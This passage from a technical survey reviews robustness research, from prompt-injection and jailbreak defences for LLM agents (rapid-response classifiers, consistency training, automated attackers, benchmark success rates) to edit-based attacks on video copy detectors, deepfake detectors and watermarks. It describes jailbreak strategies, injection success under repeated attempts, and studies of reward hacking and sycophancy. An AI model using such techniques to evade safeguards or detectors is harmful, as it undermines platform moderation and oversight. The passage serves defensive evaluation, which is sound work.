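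PIPETTE does better, but these searches are not fully adaptive attacks. They respond to what the agent does, but they use standard prompts that aren't designed to beat PIPETTE's two checks. The model that rewrites the injections is also small, with 4 billion parameters. He and colleagues expect that searches with a larger budget might find more successful attacks.

AgentDyn's test tasks are new, but the setting is partly familiar because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. The two share tools for email, calendars and banking, and some injections in both have similar goals, such as sending money to the attacker.

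### Variants of a few observed attacks

Rewordings are more useful for blocking a strategy that the developer has already seen. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this with six jailbreak strategies in *Rapid Response*. For each strategy, they had a language model use one successful example to write 1,000 variants that applied the same approach to other harmful requests. They then trained a classifier on the variants and on harmless prompts to screen requests before the main model received them.

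The classifier cut the success rate of new attacks from the same six strategies by 99.6%, averaged over three target models. It also cut the success rate of modified versions of those strategies, which were held out of training, by 93.6%. For example, one strategy is to write requests in code, and its modified version used a code that was not in the training examples. Other modified versions added character edits such as misspellings. The test did not include any entirely new strategies.

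Generating more variants per example greatly improved the defence. This fits with PIPETTE's results, because all the test attacks used strategies that the variants covered. Training a classifier on many rewordings of one attack strategy can teach it to recognise that strategy well without preparing it for others.

The method works only after somebody notices a successful attack, so it cannot prevent the first one. The classifier refused few additional harmless requests, but Peng and colleagues took the test requests from WildChat, the same dataset as the harmless training examples. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result.

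### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way on a plain prompt and an altered copy of it, much as AugMix does with images. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this method on language models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

In the output version, the model answers a plain request, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer to an altered copy of that request. If the model refuses a direct harmful request, it learns to refuse the same request inside a role-play. The training answers come from the current model, so the developer doesn't need to write them and they can't be out of date.

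The internal version instead compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{altered}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here h is the list of activations at token t and layer l, θ are the parameters being trained, and θ₀ are the original parameters, which stay fixed. The average covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

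On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the output version cut jailbreak success on the ClearHarm test from 67.8% to 2.9%. Across two tests, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 5.7% of the time with the output version and 38.1% with the internal version. But the output version answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 88.3% for the internal version. This comparison used only 191 requests, which are not typical of what users ask.

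The jailbreak tests included both strategies used in training and new ones, but Irpan and colleagues report a single combined figure. Their results therefore don't show how much of the protection carries over to new strategies.

Consistency training also copies whatever the model already does. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request, since otherwise they might have taught it to be consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the method reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task, but increased sycophancy, in which it agrees with the user too readily. The suggested reason is that reward hacking varies from prompt to prompt, while sycophancy is already consistent.

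Irpan and colleagues found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. They paired each neutral question with a copy in which the user favoured a wrong answer, so answering both consistently meant ignoring the user's opinion. Whether the method helps seems to depend on which behaviour the model is trained to copy.

### What developers report

PIPETTE collects its attacks once, against the original model, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear only after retraining. OpenAI uses an attacker called GPT-Red to train its commercial models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red trains alongside a group of defending models. It earns rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

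OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as its best model from four months earlier on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, but it was trained against GPT-Red, so this result measures robustness to a familiar attacker.

Outside tests give less favourable results. The security company Gray Swan has a benchmark of 1,130 indirect injection attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The table gives success rates in percent from the system card, the report released with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a passage that contains most of them.

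| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 5.5 |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 43.9 |

Sol is barely better than GPT-5.5 against Gray Swan's indirect injections. OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks, so this comparison doesn't measure the whole effect of that training. But it does suggest that the recent sixfold gain on direct injections carried over poorly to these indirect ones.

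A single attempt on Sol succeeds 3.1% of the time, but at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 20% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, that figure would be about 38%. It is probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An automated attacker can also make far more than 15 attempts, if only by repeating random edits.

According to VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, attacks on the model while it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

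Even coding results depend on the test. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model is not necessarily weaker, since the attackers and environments may differ.

For Opus 5 in a web browser, The Space Lab reports an attack success rate of 3.7% without additional safeguards. With them, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and a new kind of attack could succeed more often. The safeguards include detectors that scan what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions, so training alone did not produce this result.

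Gray Swan now also publishes its own comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that its success rates within 15 attacks range from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The models differ in too many ways to show how much training on attacks contributed to this gap.

Willison (2026) thinks that developers make prompt injections much harder to carry out by training models against these attacks. He still advises against using a model wherever an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker could still succeed even after 6,000 failed attempts by others.

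## What does augmentation buy for video models and for systems that match or trace edited media?

The benefit of augmentation is clearer for systems that match edited copies of pictures and videos than for models that recognise actions in videos. Matching systems train directly on edited copies, and the best can find a picture even after most of it has been cropped away. For action recognition, two large studies disagree on whether, and how much, training on corrupted clips helps. Watermarking systems can be trained to make watermarks that survive a list of edits, but the watermarks may not survive when another model rebuilds the media.

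### Editing frames, time and sound

Editors can change a video's individual frames, its timing or its soundtrack. Frame edits are image edits, such as blurring or cropping, applied to each frame. Timing edits change which frames appear, in what order and for how long. Examples include speeding up a clip, trimming it, dropping frames and splicing it into another video. Soundtrack edits, such as muting or re-encoding, don't change the picture, but timing edits have to change the sound too or it will go out of sync with the picture.

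An edit's random settings also need a rule for how they vary over time. Suppose the software changes each frame's brightness by a separate random amount with a standard deviation of 10 levels. The brightness difference this adds between neighbouring frames has a standard deviation of 10√2, or about 14 levels, so the clip flickers. A real colour filter changes every frame by the same amount and adds no flicker. But some real damage does vary between frames, either independently, like camera noise, or gradually, like the movement from a shaky hand.

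Compressing each frame as a separate JPEG also doesn't reproduce every effect of video compression. Video codecs store some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames, so an error in one frame can spread to others.

### Action recognition

An action-recognition model labels a clip with the activity it shows, such as swimming. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested these models under 12 types of corruption, each at five severities, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*. The table shows percent accuracy on a 200-class subset of Kinetics, a collection of short human-activity clips. The first two models are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the frames, and TimeSformer is a transformer.

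| Model | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | H.265 compression, constant quality | Changed frame rate | Lost data packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 61.6 | 71.9 | 65.9 |
| SlowFast | 69.2 | 33.4 | 40.7 | 59.1 | 68.5 | 62.2 |
| TimeSformer | 82.2 | 74.7 | 55.3 | 73.0 | 81.1 | 75.4 |

Changing the frame rate does very little harm, but this may be because the models rarely need timing. Many Kinetics activities are recognisable from the scene. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) compared Kinetics with SSv2, a dataset of simple actions with everyday objects in which the order of events matters more. Under edits in time, such as reversing, shuffling and freezing frames, SlowFast kept 93% of its clean accuracy on Kinetics but only 48% on SSv2. Some of the SSv2 loss may not be a failure,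 since a clip of someone opening a drawer shows someone closing it when played backwards.

Yi and colleagues report that training on noise or other corruptions lowered both clean accuracy and robustness, but Schiappa and colleagues found that some augmentations improved robustness. They trained on some edits at severities 1 to 3 and tested at severities 4 and 5, with other edits held out. Training on frame edits made a ResNet-50 more robust. PixMix did too, even though the researchers blended a different picture into each frame. Training on a mixture of edits made the ResNet-50 less robust. MViT, a transformer, benefited less.

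They also collected 4,708 real clips with unusual lighting, scenery, actors and other changes. MViT outperformed ResNet-50 on these clips after ordinary training, but ResNet-50 did better when both had trained on altered clips. This suggests that the effect of augmentation depends on the network, and that gains on artificial edits can carry over to some real changes.

There is little evidence that training on still images or frame edits prepares a video model for changes in timing. A model that ignores timing will pass many tests of robustness to these changes, so a useful experiment needs data like Something-Something V2 (SSv2), where recognizing the action often depends on timing, and edits that keep the action the same.

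Neither study used optimised attacks, so their results describe only average-case robustness. A clip of 32 colour frames at 224 by 224 pixels has about 4.8 million values. In the earlier linear example, an attacker's advantage over random noise would grow from a factor of 55 for a CIFAR image to about 2,200 for this clip.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and its partners launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2019 to find models that could recognise face-swapped videos. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers added no edits to the 119,154 training clips but edited about 79% of the 4,000 clips in the public test, so entrants had to supply their own augmentation.

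The hidden test had 10,000 clips, half from the internet and half new contest clips, again with edits on about 79%. The organisers added greyscale and some overlays that the public test lacked, including a dog mask and a flower crown like those in social media apps. Papakipos and Bitton write that AugLy's edits influenced which five teams won.

The contest ranked entries by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

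$$\text{log loss}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the correct answer for clip i. Lower scores are better, and a model that answers 50% every time scores 0.69.

In Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best model on the public test scored 82.56% accuracy and the best on the hidden test scored 65.18%. These scores come from different models, so the gap doesn't show how much one model declined. The hidden-test winner, by Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the public test, and the other four winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

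The figures may not be accuracies either. The Deepfake Detection Challenge website lists the same 65.18% as "average precision". Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and e^−0.42798 is 0.6518, so the 65.18% is probably the geometric mean of the probabilities p_i, not the share of clips that the model classified correctly.

On the hidden test's contest clips, Seferbekov's log loss was 0.198, equivalent to 82.0% by the same conversion and almost the same as the best public result. On internet videos it was 0.661, or 51.7%. Most of the apparent decline therefore seems to come from the internet videos rather than the new edits.

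Difficulty still varied by edit. Noise and overlaid faces were among the hardest. Flips, blur and rotation were among the easiest, which Dolhansky and colleagues attribute to their common use in training. The flower crown was the hardest overlay even though it covers only part of the forehead. The dog mask covers the nose and mouth but was one of the easier ones. Neither overlay was in the public test, so novelty alone doesn't explain the difference.

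The winners used more specialised augmentation than the organisers did. Seferbekov hid parts of faces during training, and another team used Mixup. Because the teams also used different networks and ensembles, we cannot tell from the ranking how much these augmentations contributed.

Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms on a platform where fakes are rare. When Seferbekov's model caught 90% of the fake internet videos, 53.9% of the videos it flagged were fake. If real videos were 100 times as common relative to fakes, that share would drop to

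$$\frac{0.539}{0.539+100\times0.461}\approx1.2\%$$

### Matching edited pictures

Copy detection checks whether two pictures come from the same original. A platform can use it to find new copies of a banned picture, even if someone has added a caption or a border. Papakipos and Bitton say that Facebook's copy detector, SimSearchNet, was trained on AugLy edits for this task.

Augmentation has a more central role here than in classification because it supplies the examples of a match. A typical method makes two edited copies of each training picture, turns every copy into a list of numbers called a descriptor, and minimises

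$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)+\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_j^-)/\tau)}$$

Here z and z⁺ are the descriptors of two copies of one picture, the z_j⁻ are descriptors of other pictures, and sim measures similarity. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar of the other pictures. Training makes the descriptors of copies more similar and those of different pictures less similar, so the edits used in training define what counts as a copy.

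The 2021 Image Similarity Challenge tested systems that match edited images to their originals, using a reference set of one million pictures. The organisers set the strength of the edits according to how well baseline systems performed (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021, *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge*). AugLy made about 60% of the edited queries, and people made the rest by hand (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022, *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*). The final test had 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 matched a reference picture, and included edits absent from the development set.

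The organisers ranked entries by micro-average precision (μAP). A system lists all its proposed matches in order of confidence, and the score is

$$\mu\mathrm{AP}=\sum_i P(i)\,[R(i)-R(i-1)]$$

P(i) is the share of the first i matches that are correct, and R(i) is the share of all true matches found by that point. Suppose there are two true matches, and a system lists a correct match, a wrong one and then the other correct one. Its score is 1 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.83. Confident false matches lower the score, which is appropriate for a system that must search through mostly unrelated pictures.

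VisionForce, the top-ranked documented entry in the track that allowed any matching method, found the original about half the time when a crop left only 6% to 12% of its area, and about 80% of the time when the original covered less than 20% of a larger picture. The entry used 33 networks and compared regions as well as whole pictures. Its developers found that richer augmentation helped significantly. Storing descriptors for all the reference pictures took about 900 gigabytes, compared with one gigabyte for the simpler track.

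Pasting a picture onto an unrelated one was generally the hardest edit. VisionForce also did poorly on vertical flips, and two other entries struggled with rotation. Papakipos and colleagues think these entries probably had not been trained on the edits they struggled with. Each additional edit to the same picture did more harm than the one before, so testing one edit at a time can make a system look more robust than it is.

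The final test included optimised perturbations, which did relatively little harm on average. The organisers computed them against standard networks, not the entries themselves. One entry had an average precision of 0.42 on perturbations made with a DINO network but 0.69 on those made with a ResNet-50. The small average effect is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can target the matching system directly.

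### Matching edited videos

*The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar contest for video. Contest queries contained copied segments with two to five AugLy edits, such as overlays, speed changes and re-encoding at lower quality. The validation set added noise, pixelation, camera shake and a grid that imitates a video call. Blur and the social media screenshot appeared only in the final test.

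The table gives the final μAP in percent. The localisation track also required entrants to find when the copied segment began and ended.

| Track | Organisers' baseline | LINE CVL | Friendship First | WeChat CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60.5 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 87.2 |
| Localisation | 44.1 | 70.4 | 77.1 | 91.5 |

Speed changes were among the easiest edits because the systems compared individual frames. Crops, screenshots and layouts that combined several videos were among the hardest. The training data included crops but not screenshots, so an edit's difficulty did not depend only on whether the training data included it. The organisers removed all soundtracks for privacy, so the results do not cover edited sound.

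WeChat CV scored well partly because every copy in the contest had been edited. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-level Detection Method for Video Copy Detection*, describe their winning system, which first checks whether a video has edits. In the contest, it could safely dismiss videos that had none. Fojcik and Syga (2025), in *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection*, gave the system 100 exact copies of reference videos, and it recognised none of them.

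The winning system also takes one frame from each second at a fixed position, which an attacker can exploit. Fojcik and Syga compared this sampling with a method that finds scene changes and takes the frame midway between them. The table gives μAP on a subset of 1,681 queries, so the scores are not comparable with those from the final test.

| Edit | Winning system | Frames between scene changes |
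|---|---|---|
| None | 0.934 | 0.930 |
| 1.5 times the speed | 0.871 | 0.930 |
| Half speed | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| Random black frames, 1 in 25 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| Middle frame of every second black | 0.371 | 0.884 |

Randomly placed black frames lowered the winning system's score by about six points, while a similar number placed where the system samples the video lowered it by 56. The 56-point drop needs checking, because Fojcik and Syga report the same resulting score, 0.3705, for a discarded version of their method. Viewers might well notice a regular flicker, since each black frame would last about 42 milliseconds at 24 frames per second, although Fojcik and Syga describe the frames as imperceptible.

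Fojcik and Syga's replacement withstands the speed changes because the test kept every frame and changed only the playback rate, so the method can pick the same frames each time. Speeding up a clip by dropping frames would be a harder test. An attacker who knew the method could also black out the midpoints between scene changes, or insert flashes that look like new scenes. Fojcik and Syga did not design such an attack against their final method, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown.

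### Detectors of generated video after re-encoding

Video platforms usually resize or re-encode uploads, as Pizzi and colleagues note, so a detector of generated video has to work on compressed copies. Compression can hide the traces a generator leaves or create similar ones, as it does with synthetic speech. The Deepfake Detection Challenge lowered the encoding quality of some test clips, but its fakes were face swaps made before 2020, while current generators can make an entire scene.

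Recent evidence on this problem is thin. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest whose training set included a sample of the degradations to expect, so the final ranking measures how well entrants prepared for partly familiar degradations. The organisers also scored the top entries on a private test set and saw no major changes in rank, which suggests that the teams had not just fitted the public test.

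*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest with 337 participants and 57 final submissions. The top methods combined large pre-trained models, ensembles and training on degraded examples, which is a form of augmentation. The ranking doesn't show how much augmentation helped, because the systems differed in other ways too. It also doesn't show how well detectors of fully generated video withstand re-encoding.

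### Watermarks that learn to survive edits

A watermark hides a message in a picture, recording or video before anyone shares it. Software can later read the message to trace where the file came from. Developers can train an encoder E to hide the message and a decoder D to read it, with augmentation between the two:

1. Take a picture x and a random message m, such as 48 bits.
2. Let the encoder produce a marked picture that looks almost the same as x.
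3. Draw a random edit T, such as a crop or JPEG compression, and apply it.
4. Let the decoder guess the message, then update both networks to reduce the errors and the visible change.

The objective is

$$\min_{E,D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,m,T}\Big[\ell\big(D(T(E(x,m))),m\big)+\lambda\,d\big(E(x,m),x\big)\Big]$$

The first term counts mistakes in the message, and the second measures how much the watermark changes the picture. The gradient passes through the edit to the encoder, which learns to place the message where it stays readable after the listed edits. For JPEG compression, developers can substitute an approximate gradient, as attackers do against JPEG defences.

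The edits used to train a watermarking model might include noise, filters and codecs for audio. For video, they should include trimming, dropped frames and video compression as well as edits to individual frames. Repeating the message in every frame makes it easier to recover. If the decoder reads a bit correctly in 70% of frames and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 frames is right about 98% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because a codec often damages neighbouring frames in the same way.

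A watermark detector can tolerate some wrong bits. For a 48-bit message, it might require at least 41 matches, which an unmarked picture would reach by chance about three times in ten million. If an edit flips each bit independently 5% of the time, the watermark still passes more than 99% of the time. At a 40% flip rate, only about one copy in 8,000 passes, even though each bit is still right more often than chance.

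Regeneration can cause such errors. An attacker passes the picture through a generative model, which rebuilds it from a compressed or noisy version. The model is designed to produce a plausible picture with the same content, which doesn't require reproducing a watermark too faint for viewers to see. Regeneration can replace every pixel, whereas a crop leaves the rest of the watermark intact.

The mathematics of randomized smoothing gives one limit on what can survive. Suppose the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and then uses a model to remove it. Let w be the difference between the marked and unmarked picture, and let α be the detector's false-alarm rate on unmarked copies of this picture after the same treatment. The share of marked copies that it can catch is at most

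$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The noise makes the distributions of the watermarked and unmarked versions overlap. The denoising model sees only the noisy picture, so it cannot restore information about the watermark. If a watermark changes every value in a 256-by-256 colour picture by one level, its L2 norm, ‖w‖₂, is about 1.74 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, no detector can detect more than about 10% of the marked copies.

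Doubling the watermark's strength raises this limit to almost 99%, so regeneration is not guaranteed to remove every watermark. The attacker can add more noise, but the model must then fill in more of the picture. A watermark that changes the overall composition has a much larger ‖w‖₂ and may survive better, but adding one to an existing photograph would change what the photograph shows.

Developers can also train a watermark to survive regeneration, in which a generative model rebuilds the file. The watermark may then survive the models used in training, but another model could rebuild the file differently. Abdullah and colleagues' speech detector had a similar weakness with neural codecs left out of its training. A watermark is a different system, but testing it only with the generative model used in training would not show whether it survives others.

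## How should a claim of robustness from augmentation be tested?

Developers should test a claim of robustness on random edits and against an attacker who searches for damaging ones, because a model can do well on the former and badly against the latter. They should also test on edits not used in training, check that people still recognise the edited inputs, and use enough inputs to tell an improvement from chance.

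### Random draws and repeated tries

Suppose a filter misses 2% of randomly edited copies of a banned photograph. If someone uploads k copies, and each has the same independent chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model fails on each random try with probability p = 0.02, the chance of at least one failure in k = 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 149 tries, it passes 95%. Random testing can miss much rarer failures altogether. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can search for one directly.

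The formula applies to one photograph, with a fresh random edit for each try. Across many photographs the chance usually varies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out the average success rate in that case:

$$1-\mathbb{E}_i\big[(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Here p_i is the chance for photograph i. The result is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average chance, and it can be much lower. If half the photographs each have a 4% chance of getting through per edit and the filter always catches the other half, 50 tries get about 44% of photographs through. If 2% of photographs get through with every edit and the rest never do, 50 tries get only 2% through. A test with one random edit per photograph can't distinguish any of these cases, because it gives 2% in all of them. Repeated random edits have also defeated language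 models' safeguards in text, images and audio.

Attempts are also not independent when the attacker chooses the edits. An attacker who has already rotated a picture by 10 degrees learns little by rotating it by 11. Using each result to choose the next edit may let the attacker do much better than the formula predicts.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared random rotations and shifts with a search over a grid of them. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. For the search, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination.

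They also compared two ways of training on these edits. Random augmentation applies one random rotation and shift to each training image. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random edits per image and trains on the one with the highest loss. It takes about six times as long as ordinary training, because the network must process ten copies of each image before each update. The table gives accuracy in percent. Ordinary training already included random crops.

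| Dataset and training | Unedited | One random edit | Search over 775 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

On ImageNet, random augmentation raises accuracy by five points on random edits but by only 1.5 points under the search, and it lowers accuracy on unedited photographs by ten points. Worst-of-10 training adds 21 points under the search without lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, random augmentation alone achieves most of the improvement. It works far better there than noise training does against pixel perturbations, perhaps because a rotation and shift have only three parameters, so random draws cover the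 possibilities fairly well. But the ImageNet edits have the same three parameters, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The CIFAR-10 network with random augmentation also shows how inaccurate the independence formula can be. It classified 90.9% of images correctly after one random edit. If every image had the same chance of error, about 39% would be classified correctly under each of ten random edits. Engstrom and colleagues measured 79.9%, so the errors must be concentrated on a minority of images.

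Gradient search was less effective than random sampling at finding angles and shifts that fool the network. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had 62.7% accuracy after 200 gradient steps on the angle and shift, but only 20.1% under the worst of ten random edits. Gradient search gets stuck because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift change. Adversarial training on pixel perturbations didn't help much, with 6.0% accuracy under the full search.

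*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports further gains from penalizing a network for treating transformed copies of an input differently. It argues that, under certain assumptions about the data, a network can become robust to rotations and shifts without losing clean accuracy. The worst-of-10 results on ImageNet are consistent with this.

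A model's robustness to rotation can depend on the code that performs the rotation. Rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the original grid, so the software has to interpolate, for example by copying the closest pixel (nearest-neighbour) or blending the surrounding ones (bilinear). *Training or Architecture?* (2021) found that a network adversarially trained on bilinear rotations was still very vulnerable to nearest-neighbour ones. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy also dropped significantly when they filled the empty corners of rotated images with black in training and with mirrored pixels in testing, or the reverse. A developer who uses the same library for training and testing would miss such failures.

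### A search against a commercial speech detector

Resemble AI sells a detector of synthetic speech that scores recordings from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake). *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes the company's system for finding edits that fool the detector. The system has 35 types of audio edit, with about 110 variants at different settings, and combines them into chains. It needs access only to the detector's scores.

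The search starts by applying each variant to a recording and ranking the results by how far the score moved. It keeps the best, extends each with another edit, and repeats. Müller and colleagues ran it on four genuine recordings and four fake ones, which produced 17,405 chains of two or three edits. Before querying the detector, the system discarded any chain that made the speech hard to transcribe or changed the speaker's voice too much. This removed 12,558 chains (72%) and left 4,847.

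The 100 largest score shifts were all on genuine speech, and some moved the score almost all the way from genuine to fake. Someone could therefore discredit a real recording by altering it so that the detector classifies it as fake. Müller and colleagues suspect that the edits leave sounds similar to the glitches of early speech generators.

The chains also had effects that tests of single edits would miss. In one chain of three edits, the second raised the score by 0.13 and the third by 0.51.

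However, with only four genuine recordings, the 100 largest shifts are far from 100 independent findings. Müller and colleagues do not report how many of the 4,847 chains changed the verdict. The checks were automatic, so a chain could pass them and still leave a recording that sounds obviously damaged to a listener. The search covered about 2,200 chains per recording, but 110 variants make about 1.3 million chains of three, so it may have missed more harmful ones.

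The company adds the most harmful chains to the detector's training data, for both genuine and fake speech, and runs the search again. Müller and colleagues, who work for the company, give no figures for the retrained detector, so the benefit of this training is unknown. A convincing retest would use new recordings and include some edits that the retraining left out.

### Setting up a test for one filter

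The same ideas can be used to test an ordinary filter. Suppose an online marketplace bans fireworks and uses an image classifier to reject photographs of them. Its developers trained the classifier on crops, flips, colour changes and JPEG compression, and they claim this makes it robust to editing.

Testers first need a threat model, because without one it is unclear which result would disprove the claim. For example, a seller might want a marketplace's image filter to accept a photograph in which buyers can still recognise fireworks. The seller can use any ordinary editing software, sees only whether the filter accepts the picture, and gets 50 uploads before the marketplace closes the account. Carlini and colleagues recommend also assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A filter that resists a fully informed attacker should also resist a less informed one, but the reverse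 isn't necessarily true.

The developers next check the labels by showing edited photographs to people who haven't seen the originals and asking what is for sale. They might drop any setting at which fewer than 90% of the fireworks remain recognisable. They should do this before running the filter, so that its mistakes can't influence which edits they remove. Harmless photographs need the same check, because pasting a picture of a rocket onto a photograph of a lamp could change the correct answer.

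### Strengths, families and chains

The developers then measure accuracy at several strengths of each edit, such as captions that cover 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes a watermark for AI-generated images, reports results at both random strengths and the most severe ones. Under noise, one system in its comparison had a detection score of about 92% at random strengths but only about 81% at the most severe, a drop that an average over random strengths would not show.

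To test the filter on a held-out family, the developers can train a second copy without colour edits, test it on those edits, and repeat this for each other family. This shows how well the training method prepares a filter for unseen edits, even if the developers train the final product on every family. Overlays such as captions and emojis are already a held-out family for the fireworks filter. ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of unfamiliar optimised attacks, could supply more held-out families.

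*REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, has 35 edits in 11 groups. It allows training on familiar edits such as JPEG compression, blur and crops, but reserves neural codecs, repeated recompression, adversarial attacks and watermarks for testing. Repeated recompression is only partly new to a detector trained on single JPEG compression, so the detector's score on it should not count as evidence about robustness to a wholly new family of edits.

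*REALIS* also applies one to five edits to each picture, in random order. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) shows why such chains are needed. It tests small changes meant to stop AI systems from manipulating a portrait. One method, designed with compression in mind, held up relatively well under JPEG compression alone, but not when the testers compressed the portrait and then halved its width and height. The fireworks filter therefore needs tests on pairs and triples of edits, including pairs where both edits were used in its training.

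### Searching with a stated budget

For each fireworks photograph, the developers try 50 random edits or chains of edits and record whether any has got through after one, ten and 50 tries. They can then run a stronger search that keeps the most promising edits and extends them, as Proteus does. Because the developers can see the filter's scores and the seller can't, this search will often find failures that a seller would need more uploads to find. Sellers can also open several accounts, so 500 tries is worth testing too.

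The result should be the share of photographs that survive every attack:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} c\big(a(x_i)\big)$$

x_i is one of N photographs, 𝒜 is the set of edits tried on it, and c is 1 if the filter is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose cropping fools the filter on 10% of photographs and a caption fools it on a different 10%. The filter is 90% accurate under either edit, but a seller who can try both can fool it on 20% of the photographs. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting each input this way, which gives an accuracy of 80%, because the accuracy under the most successful single edit would be 90%.

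### Building and checking an adaptive attack

The final attack should exploit the filter's particular design. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines 13 defences. For each one, the researchers studied how it worked, listed reasons it might still fail, and built an attack around those reasons. If the fireworks filter shrinks each upload to 224 by 224 pixels, for example, the attacker might hide the fireworks in detail that disappears during shrinking. If the filter makes random crops, the attack has to average over them. Talluri, an independent researcher, proposes at least 50 random draws when testing defences that use randomness.

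A failed attack may mean that the filter is robust or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a way to check the attack by planting a failure that it ought to find:

1. Keep all the layers of the classifier except the last.
2. Take one photograph and make two groups of perturbed copies, one well inside the size limit and one exactly at the limit.
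3. Train a new last layer to give the two groups different labels. The copies at the limit are now adversarial examples by construction.
4. Run the original attack on this altered classifier. If it finds no adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim about the real one.

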